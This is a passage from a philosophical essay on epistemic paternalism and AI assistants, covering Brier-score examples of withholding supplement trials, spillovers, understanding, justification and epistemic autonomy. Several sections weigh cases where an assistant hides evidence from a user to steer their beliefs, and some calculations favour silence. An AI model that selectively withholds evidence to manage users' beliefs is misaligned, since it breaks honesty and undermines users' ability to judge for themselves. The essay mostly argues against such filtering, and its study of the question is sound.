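Partial suspicion creates its own problem, because it also affects how the user interprets silence when the assistant has nothing to hide. Suppose the user gives even odds to two possibilities: the assistant has no trial to report, or it has one and is hiding positive results. Silence is then a third more likely if the tea works, so it raises the user's credence to 0.8. If there was no trial, that rise is unjustified, and the penalty the assistant expects increases from 0.3125 to 0.34.

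### What the assistant has to assume

The tea example favours silence only if the user updates correctly, the user and assistant agree on the strength of the trial, no other question counts, and the assistant learns nothing from the user's credence of 0.75. The result depends mostly on the last condition. Agranov and Detkova (2026) make this assumption in the theoretical model of *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, where people do not revise their own credence when they discover that someone else started from a different one.

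That assumption simplifies the mathematics, but the user may have drunk the tea for years or read a trial that the assistant missed. A little deference to the user would change the result. If the user's confidence raised the assistant's starting credence from 0.5 to just over 0.61, the positive result would raise it to about 0.825, halfway between the user's 0.75 and 0.9. With any higher starting credence, the assistant would expect disclosure to help.

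*The Complexity of Agreement* raises the possibility that two people who seem to start from different credences actually started from the same ones and then had different experiences. In that case, they hold different evidence, and neither has an obvious reason to favour their own credence just because it is theirs.

Instead of staying silent, the assistant could share the positive result and explain why it started at 0.5. Perhaps it knows that most herbal remedies fail in trials. If it told the user that too, the user might well end up near 0.75. Silence would be the better choice only if the assistant could not convey its reasons or had none. If it had none, its claim to be improving the user's beliefs would be weak.

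### People who misweigh evidence

Most defences of withholding evidence rest on the idea that people weigh evidence badly, not that they have different starting points. *On Epistemic Agency* (Ahlstrom 2010), a dissertation by the philosopher who now publishes as Ahlstrom-Vij, gives the psychological evidence for his claim that people overrate their own reasoning and so make too little use of better methods.

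Psychologists illustrate the problem with a statistical model that reliably predicts whether someone will go to the cinema in a given week. Anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the model. But people see such exceptions far more often than they occur, so they override good models too often. Ahlstrom reports studies in which financial analysts and others abandoned reliable models more readily the more confident they were in their own judgment. Paying people for accuracy did not correct the overconfidence, and neither did urging them to do better.

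Ahlstrom concludes that we have some reason to make people use a method where we care about accuracy and researchers have shown that the method beats current practice. His main example is medical diagnosis, where statistical models have a better record than unaided clinicians. He accepts that this may leave a few unusually good judges worse off, as long as the population gains overall. The later requirement that everyone affected be highly likely to benefit is harder to meet.

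The argument works well for diagnostic models, because researchers have compared them with clinicians' judgments. It gives less support to an assistant that leaves out studies because of a guess about how users will react. One of Ahlstrom's own findings also suggests a gentler remedy, since rigorous feedback reduced overconfidence, and people who received it relied more on the models and performed better. He doubts that such training is practical on a large scale, but it may be more practical for software that talks to the same person every day.

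Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in experiments, sports betting and financial markets that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. This supports the worry about weak studies, since the flawed supplement trial is the kind of study that people would overrate.

Suppose that the three sound trials have left both the user and the assistant with a credence of 0.2 that the supplement improves sleep. The flawed trial's result is 1.2 times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't, so it should raise that credence only to 0.23. The user treats the result as four times as likely and jumps to 0.5. The assistant expects a Brier penalty of 0.25 if it shows the trial without comment and 0.178 if it hides it. But if the assistant explained the flaws and the user then treated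 the result as at most 1.4 times as likely, showing the trial would score at least as well as hiding it. Hiding the trial looks better mainly because it is being compared with showing the trial without an explanation.

People are also poor at predicting how others will react to evidence. In Agranov and Detkova's experiment, participants predicted how information would change another person's beliefs. They expected that person to be fairly rigid, and to respond only slightly more to a highly accurate source than to a poor one. They also overestimated how much others neglected their own starting credences. A person deciding whether to withhold a weak study could easily misjudge how much harm it would do. An assistant might predict better, but its developers would need to measure that.

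### Mustard's omission

All these calculations score a single question, but hidden evidence usually bears on more than one. Hiding a fact can protect a person's belief on one question and damage their beliefs on another. This effect is an epistemic spillover. The term "spillover" comes from economics, where a factory's pollution is a spillover that harms third parties, but an epistemic spillover can harm the person the filterer is trying to help.

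In a hypothetical murder case, Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green. Wadsworth's fingerprints are on the weapon, he has no alibi, and Green was about to report him for insurance fraud. Some evidence also points to Scarlett, who had a bitter divorce from Green and was seen leaving the mansion that evening. Mustard wants Peacock to reach the right conclusion, and he knows she already makes too much of the divorce. He therefore tells her all the evidence against Wadsworth but leaves out the sighting of Scarlett. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it.

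Unknown to Mustard, Peacock also knows that Scarlett works for a large insurance company and has gambling debts that she must pay soon. Neither fact means much alone, but together with the sighting they strongly suggest that Scarlett was Wadsworth's partner in the fraud. She was, and Peacock would have worked it out if Mustard had not kept the sighting from her.

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between the two questions. Without the sighting, let Peacock's credence be 0.9 that Wadsworth is the killer and 0.1 that Scarlett was in on the fraud, for a total Brier penalty of 0.82. With it, her credences might be 0.7 and 0.8, for a total of 0.13. If Mustard's fears were justified, the sighting might instead cut her credence in Wadsworth's guilt to 0.2. The total would then be 0.68, still better than 0.82 if the questions count equally. In that case, hiding the sighting would give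 the lower penalty only if the murder counted more than about 1.2 times as much as the fraud. That weighting is quite plausible, but Mustard never made the comparison because he didn't know there was a second question.

Spillovers could be good as well as bad, because a hidden fact might have misled Peacock about the fraud too. But people who filter evidence usually have a specific reason to expect bad reasoning on one question, and their audience handles most everyday evidence well enough, such as wet streets as a sign of rain. On the questions where the audience reasons well, losing evidence is more likely to hurt than to help, for much the same reason that free evidence is attractive in Good's theorem.

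Someone who filters evidence to give a person a true belief on one question may leave them with false beliefs on others. To rule this out, the filterer needs to know what else the person knows, since the same fact can support different conclusions for people with different background evidence. The filterer also needs expertise beyond the original question. For example, a climate scientist might persuade a sceptical conservative by talking only about green jobs, leaving that person with a true belief about the climate but a false one about what climate policy costs. To foresee this, the scientist would have to make judgments about economics, which may be well outside their competence.

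The problem mostly doesn't arise in a courtroom, because a trial has one question that matters far more than the rest, and jurors can read whatever they like once it is over. Simpson likewise thinks that controlling information is less troubling in narrow fact-finding, where somebody has set the agenda in advance. A general-purpose assistant rarely has a fixed agenda. The person asking about a supplement may be taking another medicine, and a detail about side effects in the flawed supplement trial might matter more to them than its findings about sleep.

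### Filtering without knowing what the user knows

A filterer in Mustard's position can still tell people about evidence it expects them to misread, and add that experts have already taken that evidence into account. Philosophers call this evidential preemption. Mustard could tell Peacock about the sighting and add that it does little to weaken the case against Wadsworth. Peacock might still make too much of the divorce, but she would have the fact she needs to uncover the fraud.

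It can also supply information about reliability. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) considers forensic experts who report how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over another. The recipient doesn't know how often the expert gives similarly strong reports when the hypothesis is false. Results from validation tests, in which the truth is known, reduce that uncertainty and let the recipient decide how much weight to give the report. A Bayesian recipient never has to adopt the expert's opinion, however many tests there are. For the supplement, the assistant could say how often larger trials have confirmed the results of small trials with the same flaw. The user could then give the flawed trial less weight and still combine its details with information the assistant doesn't have.

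Neither method guarantees that the user will weigh the evidence correctly, and in the tea example the user would already do so. The assistant could report the positive result together with its own credence of 0.75. If the user then settled halfway between 0.75 and 0.9, the assistant would expect a penalty of about 0.193, compared with 0.21 for disclosing the result alone and 0.1875 for silence. By the assistant's own reckoning, silence would still be better by about 0.006. This assumes that the assistant's starting credence was right and that the result matters to nothing else the user cares about.

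## What does understanding add to true belief?

Someone could do very well on any of the measures used so far by memorising correct answers, and still be unable to explain them or to answer a new question of the same kind. Philosophers who want to count understanding as well as true belief think this person is missing something important. Veritists mostly agree, but many say that a proper concern for truth already accounts for it.

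### Two kinds of understanding

A person can understand why something is so, such as why a house burned down, or understand a subject matter, such as fire safety or politics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports Grimm's suggestion that a subject matter is like a system whose parts depend on one another.

Understanding why something happened is connected to understanding a subject, since nobody understands why faulty wiring burned down a house without knowing a little about how fires start. Pritchard, in *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry*, treats understanding why as more basic, and thinks that people come to understand a subject by combining many pieces of this kind of understanding. Elgin starts from the subject as a whole. If Pritchard is right, one could test a person's understanding one question at a time, whereas on Elgin's view one would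 also have to look at how their answers fit together.

In a 2013 paper, Pritchard uses the example of a house fire to distinguish understanding from knowledge. A parent tells a child that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child now knows the cause, because the parent is a reliable source. But Pritchard says the child doesn't understand why the house burned down unless he has some idea of how faulty wiring can start a fire. An adult who hears the same explanation usually understands, because most adults know that bad wiring can spark or overheat.

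In *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, Lawler describes what the child lacks using a question from the philosopher Bradford Skow, "What does that have to do with it?" A good answer gives the facts or principles that connect this cause with this effect. The child believes there is a connection but can't say what it is.

### What "grasp" means

Philosophers often say that the child fails to "grasp" the explanation. The philosopher Alison Hills makes this metaphor more precise by listing abilities. On her account, someone who understands why something happened can:

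- follow another person's explanation of it;
- give an explanation themselves;
- work out, on learning of the cause, that the effect will follow;
- do the same in similar cases.

Suppose the flawed supplement trial had no comparison group. People tend to join a sleep trial when they are sleeping unusually badly, so many of them would have slept better a month later without the supplement. One user memorises the sentence "the trial misleads because it had no comparison group". Another understands why that makes the trial misleading, and notices the same problem in an advertisement for a back-pain cream whose buyers all improved. The two users may have the same credence that the supplement works, so one would have to ask them about a new case to tell them apart.

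Hills developed a similar list for moral understanding. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that the list is too narrow, partly because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. That worry seems reasonable for morality but weaker for sleep trials.

The list describes what a person can do, regardless of how they became able to do it. In one example, you ask the fire chief why your house burned down and get the right answer. Unknown to you, the street is full of impostors in uniform, and you happened to pick the real chief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers would deny that you know the cause, since you could easily have asked an impostor. Some of them, including Pritchard, think you still understand it. Morita takes the appeal of such arguments as a sign that how a person acquired a belief matters for knowledge but not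 for understanding. If so, a user who randomly picks a sound explanation from among a dozen bad ones can still come to understand, even if they were too lucky to count as knowing.

### The achievement argument

Pritchard's argument for the value of understanding grew out of a similar argument about knowledge, which he rejects. Some philosophers say that knowledge is an achievement, meaning a success due to a person's own ability, and that achievements are part of a good life. But by that definition, raising your arm is an achievement, and hardly anyone thinks it makes your life better.

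Pritchard therefore turns to strong achievements, which take either significant skill or the overcoming of a significant obstacle. Raising your arm while recovering from an operation on it might qualify. So does a brilliant shot that the tennis player Novak Djokovic plays with ease. A lot of knowledge does not, because people acquire it just by looking around or listening. The argument for understanding then runs as follows:

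1. Strong achievements are part of a good life.
2. This includes strong cognitive achievements, which people owe to their intellectual abilities.
3. Understanding why something is so always involves a strong cognitive achievement.
4. Having a true belief, or even knowledge, often involves none.
5. Understanding therefore has a value that true belief lacks.

The value in question is ethical, so a veritist can accept the conclusion and still hold that truth is the only fundamental *epistemic* good. But anyone who interferes with another person's inquiry and counts only the true beliefs that result may overlook much of what that person could have gained. Pritchard concludes that we should also judge such interference by its effect on understanding.

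To support the first premise, Pritchard asks us to imagine a life full of successes that all came from luck or were all trivially easy. Most people would agree that something is missing. But this judgment is about a whole life, and it doesn't show that every further strong achievement improves a life that already contains plenty. Understanding why one small sleep trial misleads might add very little. He allows that other considerations can cancel or outweigh the value of a particular achievement.

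Anyone who accepts the first premise will find the second hard to reject, since a good life presumably uses the intellect. The fourth is more controversial, because some philosophers hold that all knowledge is an achievement. Pritchard needs only the weaker claim that much knowledge is not a strong achievement, and what the child knows from hearing about the wiring is a good example.

### When understanding comes easily

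The third premise is the most doubtful, because people often understand things at once. Pritchard answers that Sherlock Holmes might see immediately why a house is on fire, but only because of his prodigious skill. He adds that the skill need not be prodigious, only significant.

Most people who understand why a fire happened are not like Holmes, though. Someone who hears that a candle fell against a curtain will understand at once why the room burned. If that takes significant skill, then recognising a friend across a crowded street probably does too, and much ordinary knowledge counts as a strong achievement. If it doesn't, people can understand things without a strong achievement. Pritchard raises much the same dilemma for the defenders of knowledge.

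Lawler gives a different argument against the premise. Pritchard denies that knowledge is always an achievement, partly because people can get it from others. Suppose Tina learns from a reliable friend that Julien has the hiccups. She has to understand the sentence, but her belief is true mainly because her friend knew. Lawler argues that people can get at least some explanations in the same way. If the friend adds that Julien ate his lunch too quickly and that this set off a reflex in his diaphragm, Tina can explain how eating too quickly caused his hiccups, but most of the credit still belongs to her friend.

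Pritchard could reply that hearing the explanation is not enough, because Tina also needs the abilities on Hills's list, which nobody can hand to her. This is convincing for difficult subjects. Plenty of people have followed a proof line by line and been unable to use it the next day. But in the hiccups case, Tina probably gains the abilities almost as easily as the explanation. It seems safer to say that understanding often involves a strong achievement.

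Other philosophers doubt that understanding and knowledge are so different. Lawler reports that Grimm, Kelp and Sliwa hold that believing one thing happened because of another already requires some account of how they are connected. Sliwa thinks that anyone who knows something understands it at least a little, and that understanding it better means knowing more related things. On that view, the child with the burnt house either understands slightly or doesn't quite know the cause. Understanding would then no longer contrast with knowledge, but it would still be more than true belief.

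The argument also implies, awkwardly, that if the achievement is what matters, a muddled explanation that the user had to decipher could be worth more than a clear one that left them with the same abilities. Some people enjoy difficulty for its own sake and would rather climb Ben Nevis than reach the top by helicopter, but they chose the climb. A user who asks an assistant about a supplement has not chosen to struggle with the answer. In Croce's example of the mathematics student, the professor at least expected the struggle to make her student a better mathematician. Where extra effort brings no extra ability, it is hard to see what the person has gained. The abilities therefore seem a firmer basis for the value of understanding than the achievement of acquiring them.

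### Protecting a belief and blocking its explanation

Parents control what their children learn for more than one reason. Pritchard imagines a parent who protects a child's true beliefs by moving a joke history book out of reach in case the child takes it seriously. Parents also guide children to a good source and let them work out the answer, so that they will understand it.

The aims of true belief and understanding sometimes conflict. In Pritchard's example, someone hides a feature of a person's situation because noticing it would make her doubt some of her true beliefs. But noticing it might also be a crucial step towards understanding her situation, in which case hiding it protects her true beliefs but blocks her understanding.

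The supplement case can have this structure. Suppose the supplement does nothing and the user's credence in that is 0.9, for a Brier penalty of 0.01. The assistant mentions the flawed trial and explains what was wrong with it. The user follows most of the explanation but is a little shaken, and their credence drops to 0.8, which raises the penalty to 0.04. They also now understand that two friends believe in the supplement because both started taking it during a bad month. The assistant should have kept quiet if we score only the question about the supplement, but it may well have been right to speak if we also count understanding.

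Pritchard assumes that a veritist who wanted to maximise true belief would hide the awkward feature, and that someone who separately valued understanding would reveal it, even if that meant fewer true beliefs. But the veritist could reply that the user has also gained true beliefs about comparison groups and the friends. As in Mustard's case, scoring more questions may reverse the result.

This reply often works, but a long enough list of memorised facts could produce the same total. The user might learn twenty true sentences about comparison groups and still be misled by the advertisement for the back-pain cream. To account for this difference, the veritist would have to score the user on questions they have not met yet, such as whether the advertisement shows that the cream works. Understanding would then count as a source of future true beliefs, much as a reliable navigation system does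 for Goldman and Olsson. But if the user never meets another such case, this version of veritism implies that their understanding has added little beyond the facts they learned along with it.

### Useful falsehoods

Elgin thinks that epistemologists are wrong to put truth at the centre. In her 2017 book *True Enough*, she argues that science relies on "felicitous falsehoods", such as idealised models that scientists know are not strictly true. One example is the ideal gas law, which describes an imaginary gas whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another, yet helps people understand real gases. Elgin holds that such models are part of scientific understanding itself. A measure that counts only true beliefs would therefore mismeasure some of people's best understanding.

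Pritchard replies that scientists who use the law know that it is an idealisation, so it gives them no false beliefs. They believe, correctly, that it is a useful tool for understanding real gases. A physicist who took the law for a literal description would understand gases less well.

This deals with the gas law, but in some of Elgin's other examples people believe the falsehood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two of them. A second grader who thinks human beings descended from apes is better off than one who thinks they didn't evolve, although, according to Elgin, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. Copernicus believed that the earth moves around the sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and later astronomers gave up the idea that the earth moves around the sun in any absolute sense. Each theory improved people's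 understanding of the planets, even though the early ones made a false central claim. Pritchard can accept that someone who understands a subject has false beliefs about its peripheral details, but the false beliefs in these examples are central.

One can still credit the improvement to related truths. The child is right that human beings developed from earlier animals and are related to apes, and Copernicus was right that the earth is one of the planets. Elgin herself requires understanding to be "grounded in fact", and some such limit seems necessary. If a consistent set of beliefs were enough, two people who disagreed about everything in a subject could understand it equally well, and students who got a bad mark would have no reason to say they had only thought they understood. Martín-Villuendas (2025) writes in *Scientific Understanding* that the most widely accepted view is still that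 scientific understanding has to be true, though several philosophers have recently challenged this view.

Elgin and Pritchard both leave room for simplified explanations. Suppose a user asks why small trials are unreliable, and the assistant compares patients to coins. Ten tosses of a fair coin produce seven or more heads about one time in six, while a thousand tosses almost never produce 700 or more. The comparison is a simplification, because patients differ from one another and chance is only one of the things that can go wrong in a trial. A user who knows this benefits from the comparison without forming a false belief, but one who takes it literally may conclude that any large trial can be trusted, even one with no comparison group.

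Pritchard's reply to Elgin therefore gives an assistant a reason to say when it is simplifying. Elgin could allow that the user has understood something even without the warning, as the second grader has. But her argument does little to justify misleading people for their own good. Her main examples are falsehoods that people acknowledge as false and use to explain something. If the assistant said that no trial had ever found an effect, that simple falsehood would probably lead the user to the right conclusion, but the user would understand no better why the supplement fails.

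The same distinction applies to Bullock's teacher, who presents Newton's mechanics as the complete account of motion. Newton's theory is a very useful approximation, and students learn a lot from it. They would learn almost as much if the teacher told them it is an approximation.

### Understanding as a better hold on the truth

Veritists can explain simply why understanding is worth having. Someone who understands why the house burned down has true beliefs about electricity and heat as well as about the wiring. On this account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, understanding has more of the same value as true belief, but no special value of its own. The student who has memorised a textbook is again a problem for this account, because they may hold as many true beliefs as someone who understands the subject.

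Sosa (2021), in *On Veritism. Pritchard's Defense*, describes an extreme version of that student. Big Brother brainwashes people into believing everything in the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, and we assume that all of it is true. Sosa denies that this would be wholly good, even from a purely epistemic point of view.

Pritchard agrees these people lack something, but thinks a veritist can say what it is. He first changes the example so that someone comes to know the whole encyclopedia with a click of the fingers. That would be very desirable, he says, but the person might understand little of it. It is generally better to study neuroscience than to memorise a neuroscience textbook, because understanding gives people a grip on the truth that beliefs taken on trust do not. The brainwashed people are worse off still, since they have no idea why they believe what they do.

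Pritchard can say this because his veritism does not aim to maximise the number of true beliefs. In *Veritic Desire*, Pritchard (2021) describes the search for understanding as a refinement of a cruder drive for truth. In *Understanding and veritism*, Pritchard (2024) considers someone who gets the right answer from a recognised expert but can't make sense of it. They know the answer is correct, but it still seems they should keep inquiring. Critics infer that inquiry aims at something besides truth, and Pritchard answers that anyone who cares about the truth will want to understand it.

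Pritchard also uses the analogy of a chef who wants to make delicious food. The chef tastes the food while cooking to find out whether it is delicious, not as a second goal. In the same way, he says, we want to know and understand the truth because this is how we make sure that we have it.

The analogy works better for knowledge than for understanding. In the case of the expert, the inquirer already knows that the answer is right, so coming to understand it doesn't give them assurance that they have the truth. Pritchard's idea of a better grip fits this case better, but it raises the old question of whether the grip is good in its own right.

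Greco thinks that understanding may well be a fundamental epistemic good, and in *Pritchard's Case for Veritism* he uses Pritchard's virtuous inquirer to argue against him. Such a person seems to love understanding, knowledge and wisdom for their own sake, as well as truth. If the virtuous inquirer is our guide to what is epistemically good, we should conclude that there are several fundamental goods. Greco therefore judges that Pritchard has not made the case for veritism.

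Pritchard accepts that virtuous inquirers prize understanding, but says they do so because they care about the truth. Both philosophers expect these inquirers to behave in the same way, so observing them won't settle the disagreement. Greco's position seems stronger on one point. Pritchard's veritism treats other epistemic goods as means to truth, but a firmer grasp of a truth that someone already knows is not a means of getting that truth. It may lead them to further truths, but Pritchard himself says that a weighty truth need not lead to more truths than a trivial one. He can avoid the problem by counting this firmer grasp as part of valuing truth, but his view then differs from Greco's much less than their labels suggest.

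### Where they would still disagree

Even if everyone agreed that a user who understands why the supplement fails is better off than one who only believes that it fails, they could still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for that understanding. In the example above, the user's credence in the truth fell from 0.9 to 0.8. A veritist like Goldman would accept the loss if it led to enough true beliefs on other questions that interest the user. Someone who counts understanding separately would need to say how much it is worth, and neither these accounts nor Pritchard's veritism provides a figure.

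They may also disagree about whether an assistant can provide understanding just by giving a correct explanation. Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, points out that if understanding something only meant knowing its explanation, an accurate enough chatbot would trivially be a source of understanding. Malfatti assumes instead that understanding depends on how well a person's whole system of beliefs fits together. In that case, an explainer needs to know what the other person already thinks.

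Malfatti gives the example of a pupil on a school trip to Lake Constance who sees flamingos and asks whether they have escaped from a zoo. The teacher says that there is no zoo nearby and that the birds have probably moved north because of climate change. She works out that the pupil is surprised because the lake seems too cold for flamingos. So she points out that it is mid-November and they are both in shirts, and reminds the pupil of the green parrots they saw in the school courtyard the week before. The pupil already knew about the parrots and the warm weather but had not connected either with the flamingos.

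Malfatti calls this ability to see things from the learner's point of view "epistemic empathy". An assistant that explains the flawed trial in the same words to everyone will help some users understand it, but others will only remember what they were told. To help more of them understand, it would have to find out what each user already believes about the supplement, for instance by asking why they think their friends slept better.

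## What do justification and self-directed inquiry add?

Suppose two users read the three sound trials and become equally confident that the supplement does not improve sleep. The trials convince one of them. The other can explain the trials well, but she would have dismissed the supplement anyway because she dislikes the company that sells it. The two might do equally well on tests of true belief and understanding, but many philosophers would say that only the user who relies on the trials has a justified belief.

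### Having good evidence and using it

Epistemologists distinguish two kinds of justification. A person has propositional justification for a claim when their evidence supports it. They have doxastic justification when they also believe the claim on the basis of that evidence. The user who dislikes the company has only propositional justification. A rough test is whether the person would reconsider if the evidence changed. If the journals retracted all three trials, the user who relied on them would probably reconsider, while the other would go on believing the claim.

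In *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, Fratantonio applies this distinction to people who control what others learn. Her example is Peter, who is so scared of spiders that he always believes there are none around, even in a house full of webs. His friend Jane dusts the webs away, so his evidence now supports his belief. In another version she gets rid of the spiders too, which makes the belief true, but Peter still believes it out of fear.

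Veritists recommend following the evidence because it usually leads to the truth. Once the spiders have gone, Peter has the truth without following the evidence, so it is unclear what they could object to. They might reply that he will be mistaken in the next house, but suppose Jane goes ahead of him into every house he will ever enter, so that all his beliefs about spiders are true. Anyone who still thinks he is missing something treats justification, or the knowledge that requires it, as valuable in itself. Fratantonio takes such cases as a reason to aim at knowledge instead of true belief alone. A veritist could answer that Peter now lacks nothing, though few people would easily accept that.

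Withholding information can sometimes improve justification. In an example from Croce, Kate and her colleague Jerry are choosing job applicants. Jerry is biased against women, so Kate removes personal details from the CVs before he reads them. He can no longer rely on a bad reason and has to judge the applicants by their qualifications. Leaving out the flawed supplement trial might do the same for a user who would otherwise have relied on it. But that user would be assuming that the remaining trials were a fair sample. If she discovered that the assistant had selected them, she would have less reason to trust the conclusion.

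### What control over evidence leaves unchanged

Another of Fratantonio's characters, Jenny, knows that she should base her beliefs on evidence but can't tell good evidence from bad. She believes whatever she reads in a book, history or fantasy. Her parents take away all the fantasy books except one and leave her with history books. She happens to pick up a history book and comes to believe that the Second World War ended in 1945. Her belief is true, and she holds it because of good evidence. Many epistemologists would deny that she knows it, since she could easily have picked up the fantasy book. If her parents take that book away too, it seems plausible that she does know.

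Strong paternalism, which limits someone's evidence or changes their surroundings, can therefore produce justified beliefs and even knowledge. But Jenny is as gullible as before, and she will believe in unicorns the next time she visits an ordinary library. Fratantonio argues that a better epistemic agent has a lasting disposition to select, assess and use evidence well. Merely limiting what Jenny reads seems unlikely to give her that disposition.

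A person can have knowledge or good intellectual habits without having both. A careless thinker can know that she has hands by looking at them. Someone who stubbornly ignores misleading evidence against a fact she knows may keep knowledge that a more open-minded person would lose. Fratantonio concludes that teachers may need one method for giving students knowledge and another for improving how they think.

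Her argument is theoretical, and she accepts that the answer depends partly on experiments. After ten years of reading only history, Jenny might know what a history book looks like and be suspicious of one about unicorns. Similarly, a user who saw only sound trials might learn to expect a comparison group, but would get no practice explaining what was wrong with a trial that lacked one.

### Nudges that prompt reflection

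Fratantonio is more hopeful about nudges, which change how people encounter information or options without removing any. She defends them against the philosopher Daniella Meehan, who thinks a nudge only masks a bad intellectual habit, as bubble wrap masks the fragility of a vase. The vase still breaks as easily once the wrapping is removed. Meehan also fears that nudges make people intellectually lazy, because abilities weaken when people don't use them.

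Fratantonio replies that researchers have not settled whether the effects of nudges last. She adds that if nudges can create a bad disposition such as laziness, they might also create good ones. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because the fact that a plaster cast can weaken a leg, for example, doesn't show that a cast could strengthen one.

Her better reply concerns nudges that make people stop and think. The standard example is a picture of a fly in a urinal, which catches users' attention so that they start to aim. In education, a similar nudge might lead students to ask themselves why they believe something. An assistant could give its verdict on the supplement and then ask how the people in the flawed trial would have slept without it. Users could ignore the question, but those who tried to answer it would practise a skill they don't use when the assistant does the filtering.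 The fly example shows only that a simple prompt can make people attentive while it is in front of them, and nobody has claimed that the effect lasts once the fly is gone.

### Three claims about agency

Many philosophers discuss epistemic agency under the name "epistemic autonomy". Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, separates two aspects of it. People exercise agency when they choose which questions to pursue, and also when they weigh the reasons for an answer themselves instead of just taking someone's word for it. Philosophers and educators who value agency may be making any of these claims:

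- Agency is good in itself, so people are better off directing their own inquiry even if they learn no more truths by doing so.
- Agency is a means to truth, because people who direct their own inquiry form more true beliefs later.
- Agency is a skill that decays, so people who stop judging for themselves get worse at it.

The claim about decay needs support from one of the other claims, because losing a skill is harmful only if the skill was worth having. Dellsén makes a similar point about practice in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*. If a student thinks critically about ethics to get better at metaphysics, that explains why thinking about ethics is useful practice, but not why she should think for herself about metaphysics when she could consult someone more reliable.

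One answer is that a more reliable source is not always available. Matheson notes that people sometimes have no time to consult an expert, and that some questions have no experts. In other fields, only an expert can recognise another expert. The harm from losing skill at inquiry therefore depends on how often users will face such situations and how much skill they lose. Experiments with assistants have begun to measure the loss of skill.

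Elgin's idea that responsible judgment has to originate with the person judging gives a stronger reason to value agency, because it applies however accurate the source is. *Epistemic Ecology* (Elgin, 2025) treats people who seek knowledge as agents who construct the practices and principles by which they inquire, alone and with others, and revise them to correct their mistakes. On such a view, a user who repeats an assistant's verdict without applying any standards of their own has only passed on the assistant's judgment.

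The philosopher J. Adam Carter goes further and makes autonomy a condition of knowledge. According to Tweedt's review of *Autonomous knowledge*, Carter holds that knowledge must come about through the person who has it, without an external device compelling it. If so, the people whom Big Brother brainwashed with the encyclopedia know none of it. Any measure of knowledge would then already include some agency. But most assistants do not compel belief, so beliefs that result from ordinary steering might well meet Carter's condition.

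### Thinking for yourself with other people's help

Matheson borrows the philosopher Nathan King's phrase that autonomy means thinking "for ourselves, not by ourselves". Critics sometimes picture autonomous thinkers as refusing to take anyone's word for anything. Someone like that would know very little, since people depend on others for their language and most of their information.

In Elgin's account, individuals also depend on other people. According to the New Books Network's summary, they rely on standards that their community endorses, use them to correct themselves, and contribute to them. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, considers even the name "autonomy" misleading, because good thinking consists in thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say. Carter and Levy argue in their October 2026 book, *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, that any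 autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology.

Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, turn this idea into a graded account. They describe four typical features of an autonomous person, each of which comes in degrees:

- figuring things out oneself;
- trusting others with good reason;
- forming beliefs in ways that do not bypass one's own competences;
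- believing conscientiously.

Well-grounded trust is part of autonomy. A user who checks an assistant's record on medical questions and then accepts its answer may be more autonomous than one who rejects the answer out of pride.

The same tool can also affect two people differently. Bracker and van Woudenberg compare a nine-year-old and a professional editor who both use the writing software Grammarly. The child's autonomy is minimal, while the editor's remains high because she is competent to judge the suggestions. So a developer can't tell whether a bare verdict about the supplement undermines agency without knowing who receives it. A pharmacist could check the verdict against what she already knows, but a newcomer could only accept or reject it.

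Asking users whether they still think for themselves may not settle the matter either. Bracker and van Woudenberg describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people become dependent on a system while believing they are still competent. If this happens, a user's assurance is weak evidence of independent thinking.

If epistemic agency is a measure of being better off, that sometimes counts in favour of interfering with people. Croce imagines Sarah, who grew up in a community that believes the CIA was behind many famous crimes and never hears evidence against this. She asks her friend Mary not to discuss the subject, but Mary presents the counterevidence anyway, along with articles on how communities shut out information. Croce argues that Mary's interference is justified because Sarah becomes better able to direct her own life, even if the discovery upsets her. Whether Sarah had a right to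 be left alone is a separate question. If Mary had instead secretly blocked conspiracy websites, Sarah might have ended up with the same true beliefs but learned much less about how to inquire.

### The case for less freedom to inquire

Ahlstrom understands epistemic agency as whatever people do to reach their epistemic goals, such as gathering information, thinking it over and choosing a method. He argues that these activities have only one goal, true belief. How much freedom people should have to inquire in their own way therefore depends on the results. He concludes from the evidence of bias and overconfidence that people are often better off with less of this freedom. They may do better with a little information and a simple algorithm than with a lot of information and their own reflection. In some areas they could use the price in a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.

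This is a serious challenge to the claim that agency is a means to truth, since directing one's own inquiry is often a poor way to find it. It has less force against the claim that agency is good in itself, because Ahlstrom's starting point already rules that claim out. He defends that starting point partly by arguing that an account with one fundamental good is simpler than an account with several, so his opponents need an example that it can't explain. The case of Peter, in which Jane clears every house before he arrives, is one candidate.

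Ahlstrom's argument also leaves people free to choose their own questions, which is one kind of epistemic agency. He judges methods by how well they answer the questions people are asking, and thinks epistemologists can say little about which questions people should ask. His argument might therefore support an assistant that insists on a statistical method for judging supplements, but not one that decides the user should be asking about caffeine instead.

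### Replacing your own reasons with an authority's

Preemptionists hold that when people recognise an authority on a question, they should let the authority's judgment replace their own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski is the best-known defender of this view. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers how it would apply to an AI system far more reliable than its user in some field. On this view, a user who learns the system's answer should stop weighing their own reasons for or against it.

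The main argument for preemption is based on the authority's track record. If a source is right more often than you are, you do best by adopting its answers, and mixing in your own opinion risks making you less accurate. If an assistant correctly answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions of some kind and the user 70 per cent, the assistant is much more likely to be right when they disagree. A user who sometimes sticks to their own answer in these cases, without a special reason, will make more mistakes than one who always defers.

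But a person can keep their own opinion as evidence without letting it decide the answer. The table compares three ways of responding to the assistant's answer, assuming that the person and the assistant make errors independently and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start.

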